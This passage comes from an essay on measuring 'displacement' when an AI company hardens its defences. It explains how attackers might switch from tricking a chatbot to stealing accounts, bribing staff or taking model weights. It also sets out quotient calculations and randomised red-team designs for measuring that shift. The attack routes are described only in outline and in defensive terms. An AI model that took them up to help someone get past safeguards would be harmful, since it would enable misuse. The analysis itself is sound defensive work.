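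Planners can then consider how hard it would be for attackers to switch targets. *Understanding Your Local Displacement Potential*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, suggests that police ask how dependent offenders are on the crime, whether they know other places to commit it, whether they have or could acquire the skills for other crimes, and whether they have legitimate ways to get the same rewards. All of these questions also apply to AI. A fraudster who already uses three companies' chatbots can switch from one to another within minutes, whereas someone who knows only how to reword requests would have a lot to learn before attacking a software supplier.

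Offenders' skills can affect whether they switch targets, even when the rewards are similar. After New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crimes at the machines clearly fell, and there was no evidence that offenders moved to bank robbery or other robbery, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

The company should then monitor the route attackers are likely to try next, starting before the new defence goes live. Detection often costs less than hardening and does not require certainty about where attackers will go. Decoys suit this purpose because anyone who uses one reveals both the attack and the route. For example, a company about to tighten its network could leave false passwords where an intruder or a dishonest employee would find them.

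Planners also have to decide which displacement is acceptable. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* describes the defender's aims as protecting against attacks, deterring them, or deflecting them to less important targets. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Managing Displacement* suggests that police can sometimes accept benign displacement, such as the same crime being spread more thinly. It also warns that accepting displacement raises ethical problems, and that the main aim should be to reduce crime without moving it.

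An AI company can usually accept pushing fraudsters on to a much weaker model. If they move to a smaller rival with no safety staff, the company's own figures would improve, but the overall harm might increase. Displacement towards employees needs particular caution, because leaving them as the only way in exposes them to bribes and threats. The company should be ready to protect its staff before it makes its software that hard to breach, and should probably tell them about the risk.

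### Measuring displacement between assets

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* notes that the treated area and the catchment can be systems, facilities or methods as well as places. It gives three criteria for choosing a catchment, which are easy to apply to AI.

Planners should have a good reason to expect attackers to move to the catchment, the set of targets monitored for displaced attacks. For a company that hardens its main chatbot, the obvious catchment is its weaker models and account logins, not its data centres. The catchment should also be small enough for a few displaced incidents to be noticeable. Nothing else in it should change at the same time, a condition that Anthropic's joint changes of May 2025 would not have met.

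Choosing the catchment in advance makes a company less likely to mistake a chance rise for displacement. With 20 logs, it is likely to find a rise in at least one of them after any change, and could call that rise displacement if it chose the log afterwards.

The criminologists' quotient, which compares the change in the catchment with the change in the treated area, needs one adjustment for AI, since incidents on different assets do very different amounts of harm. Suppose that a company hardens its chatbot and that successful tricks fall from 80 a quarter to 30, while account thefts rise from 20 to 32. Nothing changes at a comparable company. The ordinary quotient is:

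(32 − 20) ÷ (30 − 80) = −0.24

By number of incidents, displacement offset about a quarter of the gain. If each theft does three times as much harm as a trick, the figure is −0.72. If it does five times as much, the figure is −1.2 and the displacement is malign. The break-even point is where a theft does 50 ÷ 12, or about four, times as much harm as a trick. The company should settle the weights before it sees the results, because almost any defence can look like a success if the weights are chosen afterwards.

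Guerette's slides recommend another measure, the weighted displacement difference, because it allows a test of whether a result could be due to chance. It adds the change in the treated area to the change in the catchment, after subtracting the changes in their controls. In the example, this is −50 + 12 = −38. If incidents are independent, the typical chance variation in such a sum is roughly the square root of all the counts added together. Leaving out the controls, which would add more uncertainty, the calculation is:

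√(80 + 30 + 20 + 32) = 12.7

The overall fall of 38 is three times its typical chance variation, so it is probably real. The rise of 12 in thefts is weaker evidence, because it is less than twice its typical chance variation of √(20 + 32) = 7.2. The company could be fairly sure that incidents had fallen and still not know whether any had moved.

### Paying people to break in

A company's log is also limited to the incidents the company noticed. Independent testers avoid this problem because they know when their attacks succeed. Companies often ask testers to attack a particular defence. To measure displacement, a company would instead give testers a goal, a budget and a free choice of route, before and after strengthening its defences.

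Suppose that 20 teams each have two weeks and the same budget to get forbidden help from a model. Before the hardening, 12 succeed. Afterwards, only 2 of 20 teams succeed if they may attack nothing but the chatbot, but 8 of 20 succeed if they may choose any route. The conventional test would report 10 fewer successes and the free-choice test only 4, so the other routes would have offset 60% of the gain:

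(8 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2) = 0.6

Rounds run one after the other would be harder to compare, because attack tools improve quickly and returning teams would know the system better. A better design would keep a private copy of the old version and randomly assign new teams to the old or the hardened version in the same weeks. The teams on the old version would then serve as a control group, which ordinary incident data lack.

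Twenty teams would be too few. A fall from 12 successes in 20 to 8 in 20 could easily be chance. For a difference between 60% and 40% to be twice its typical chance variation, each version would need about 48 teams:

0.2 = 2 × √[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ n], so n = 48

That would be expensive. Recording how long each team took and what it spent would provide more information per team than counting successes.

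Testers also behave differently from attackers. They are paid to succeed, so they rarely give up, and a company that relied on them alone would overestimate displacement. But they are not allowed to bribe, threaten or burgle anyone, so they would miss the routes through staff and buildings that worry developers most. For those routes, the company might have to simulate approaches to volunteers or ask experts to estimate the chances, as RAND did. Free-choice tests are best at showing which routes remain open and what resources each requires, but they cannot show how many real attackers would use them.

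### Obstacles

Serious incidents are rare. There have apparently been no confirmed thefts of a leading model's finished weights, for example, and no statistical method can find a change in a count that stays at zero. Companies could instead count attempts and near misses, such as uses of a decoy password, though a rise in recorded attempts may only reflect better detection.

Companies also keep incidents secret, partly for good reasons. No one can detect displacement from one company to another without comparing their records. A trusted outside body could hold the data and publish only totals, but companies may still fear lawsuits or bad publicity.

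Control groups are hard to find because every large AI company faces similar attackers and keeps changing its defences. A company could create its own by first applying a new filter to a random half of its accounts. Abusers with several accounts would shift their activity to the unfiltered ones, which would make the filter look more effective than it was. The company could measure this displacement where payment details or network addresses link the accounts.

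### Does this mean protecting everything or nothing?

A critic could argue that if attackers can always move, a company must protect every asset or might as well protect none. Bier and colleagues' model partly supports this. In it, a defender with a very large number of equally valuable targets does best to defend none of them if it cannot tell which the attacker prefers. Suppose that protecting one target costs 5 and would reduce the expected loss from an attack on it by 20. If the attacker is equally likely to choose any of N targets, the expected benefit is 20 ÷ N, which is less than the cost when there are more than four targets, even if a blocked attacker would not move to another.

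The conclusion depends on the targets being alike. Bier finds that if attackers favour one target, the defender should concentrate on that one and leave the rest, even if each of the others is worth as much. An AI company's assets differ greatly in value, and each attacker can use only a few of them. A rival laboratory wants the weights and the model's answers, while a fraudster has no interest in the data centres or the training data. The company only has to keep the two or three best routes for each serious attacker about equally difficult, rather than every route for everyone.

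Partial protection can still fail badly when close substitutes remain unprotected, as with the British steering locks. Bier gives the example of an American programme that screened shipping containers at ports handling 80% of the containers bound for the country. The programme might have greatly improved security or achieved little, depending on how easily smugglers could switch to the other ports.

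When there are too many routes to guard, Bier suggests making attacks in general less attractive, either by raising their cost or by improving the alternatives. Improving the alternatives could work for some misusers of AI. For example, a company could offer vetted biologists access to capabilities that it refuses to anonymous users, so that legitimate researchers have no reason to look for a reseller. In the earlier model, the attacker moved to stealing accounts, which was worth 25 to them. If the outside option were worth 30, they would stop instead, and the company would not need to know which route they would have tried next. This would not deter people whose purpose no company could approve.
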